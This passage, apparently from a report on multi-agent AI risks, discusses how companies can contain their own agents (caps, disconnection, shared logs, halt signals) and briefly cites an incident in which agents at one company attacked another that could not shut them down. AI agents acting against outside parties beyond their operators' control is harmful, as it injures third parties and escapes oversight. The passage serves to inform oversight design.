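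In open environments, a company can limit only what enters and leaves its own systems. It can treat claims from outside agents as unconfirmed, cap the number of orders or payments its agents make in an hour, and disconnect them if they repeatedly reach the cap. These measures protect the company but may leave outsiders exposed to errors its agents have already passed on. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents ran at one company and attacked another, which had no power to shut them down.

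The problem is still small in ordinary business. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents deliberately. Those that do usually use a single hand-off that passes along the original request in full. Companies starting to link their agents to those of suppliers and customers could agree on identifiers, shared logs and halt signals in the first contract, while there are few connections to change.
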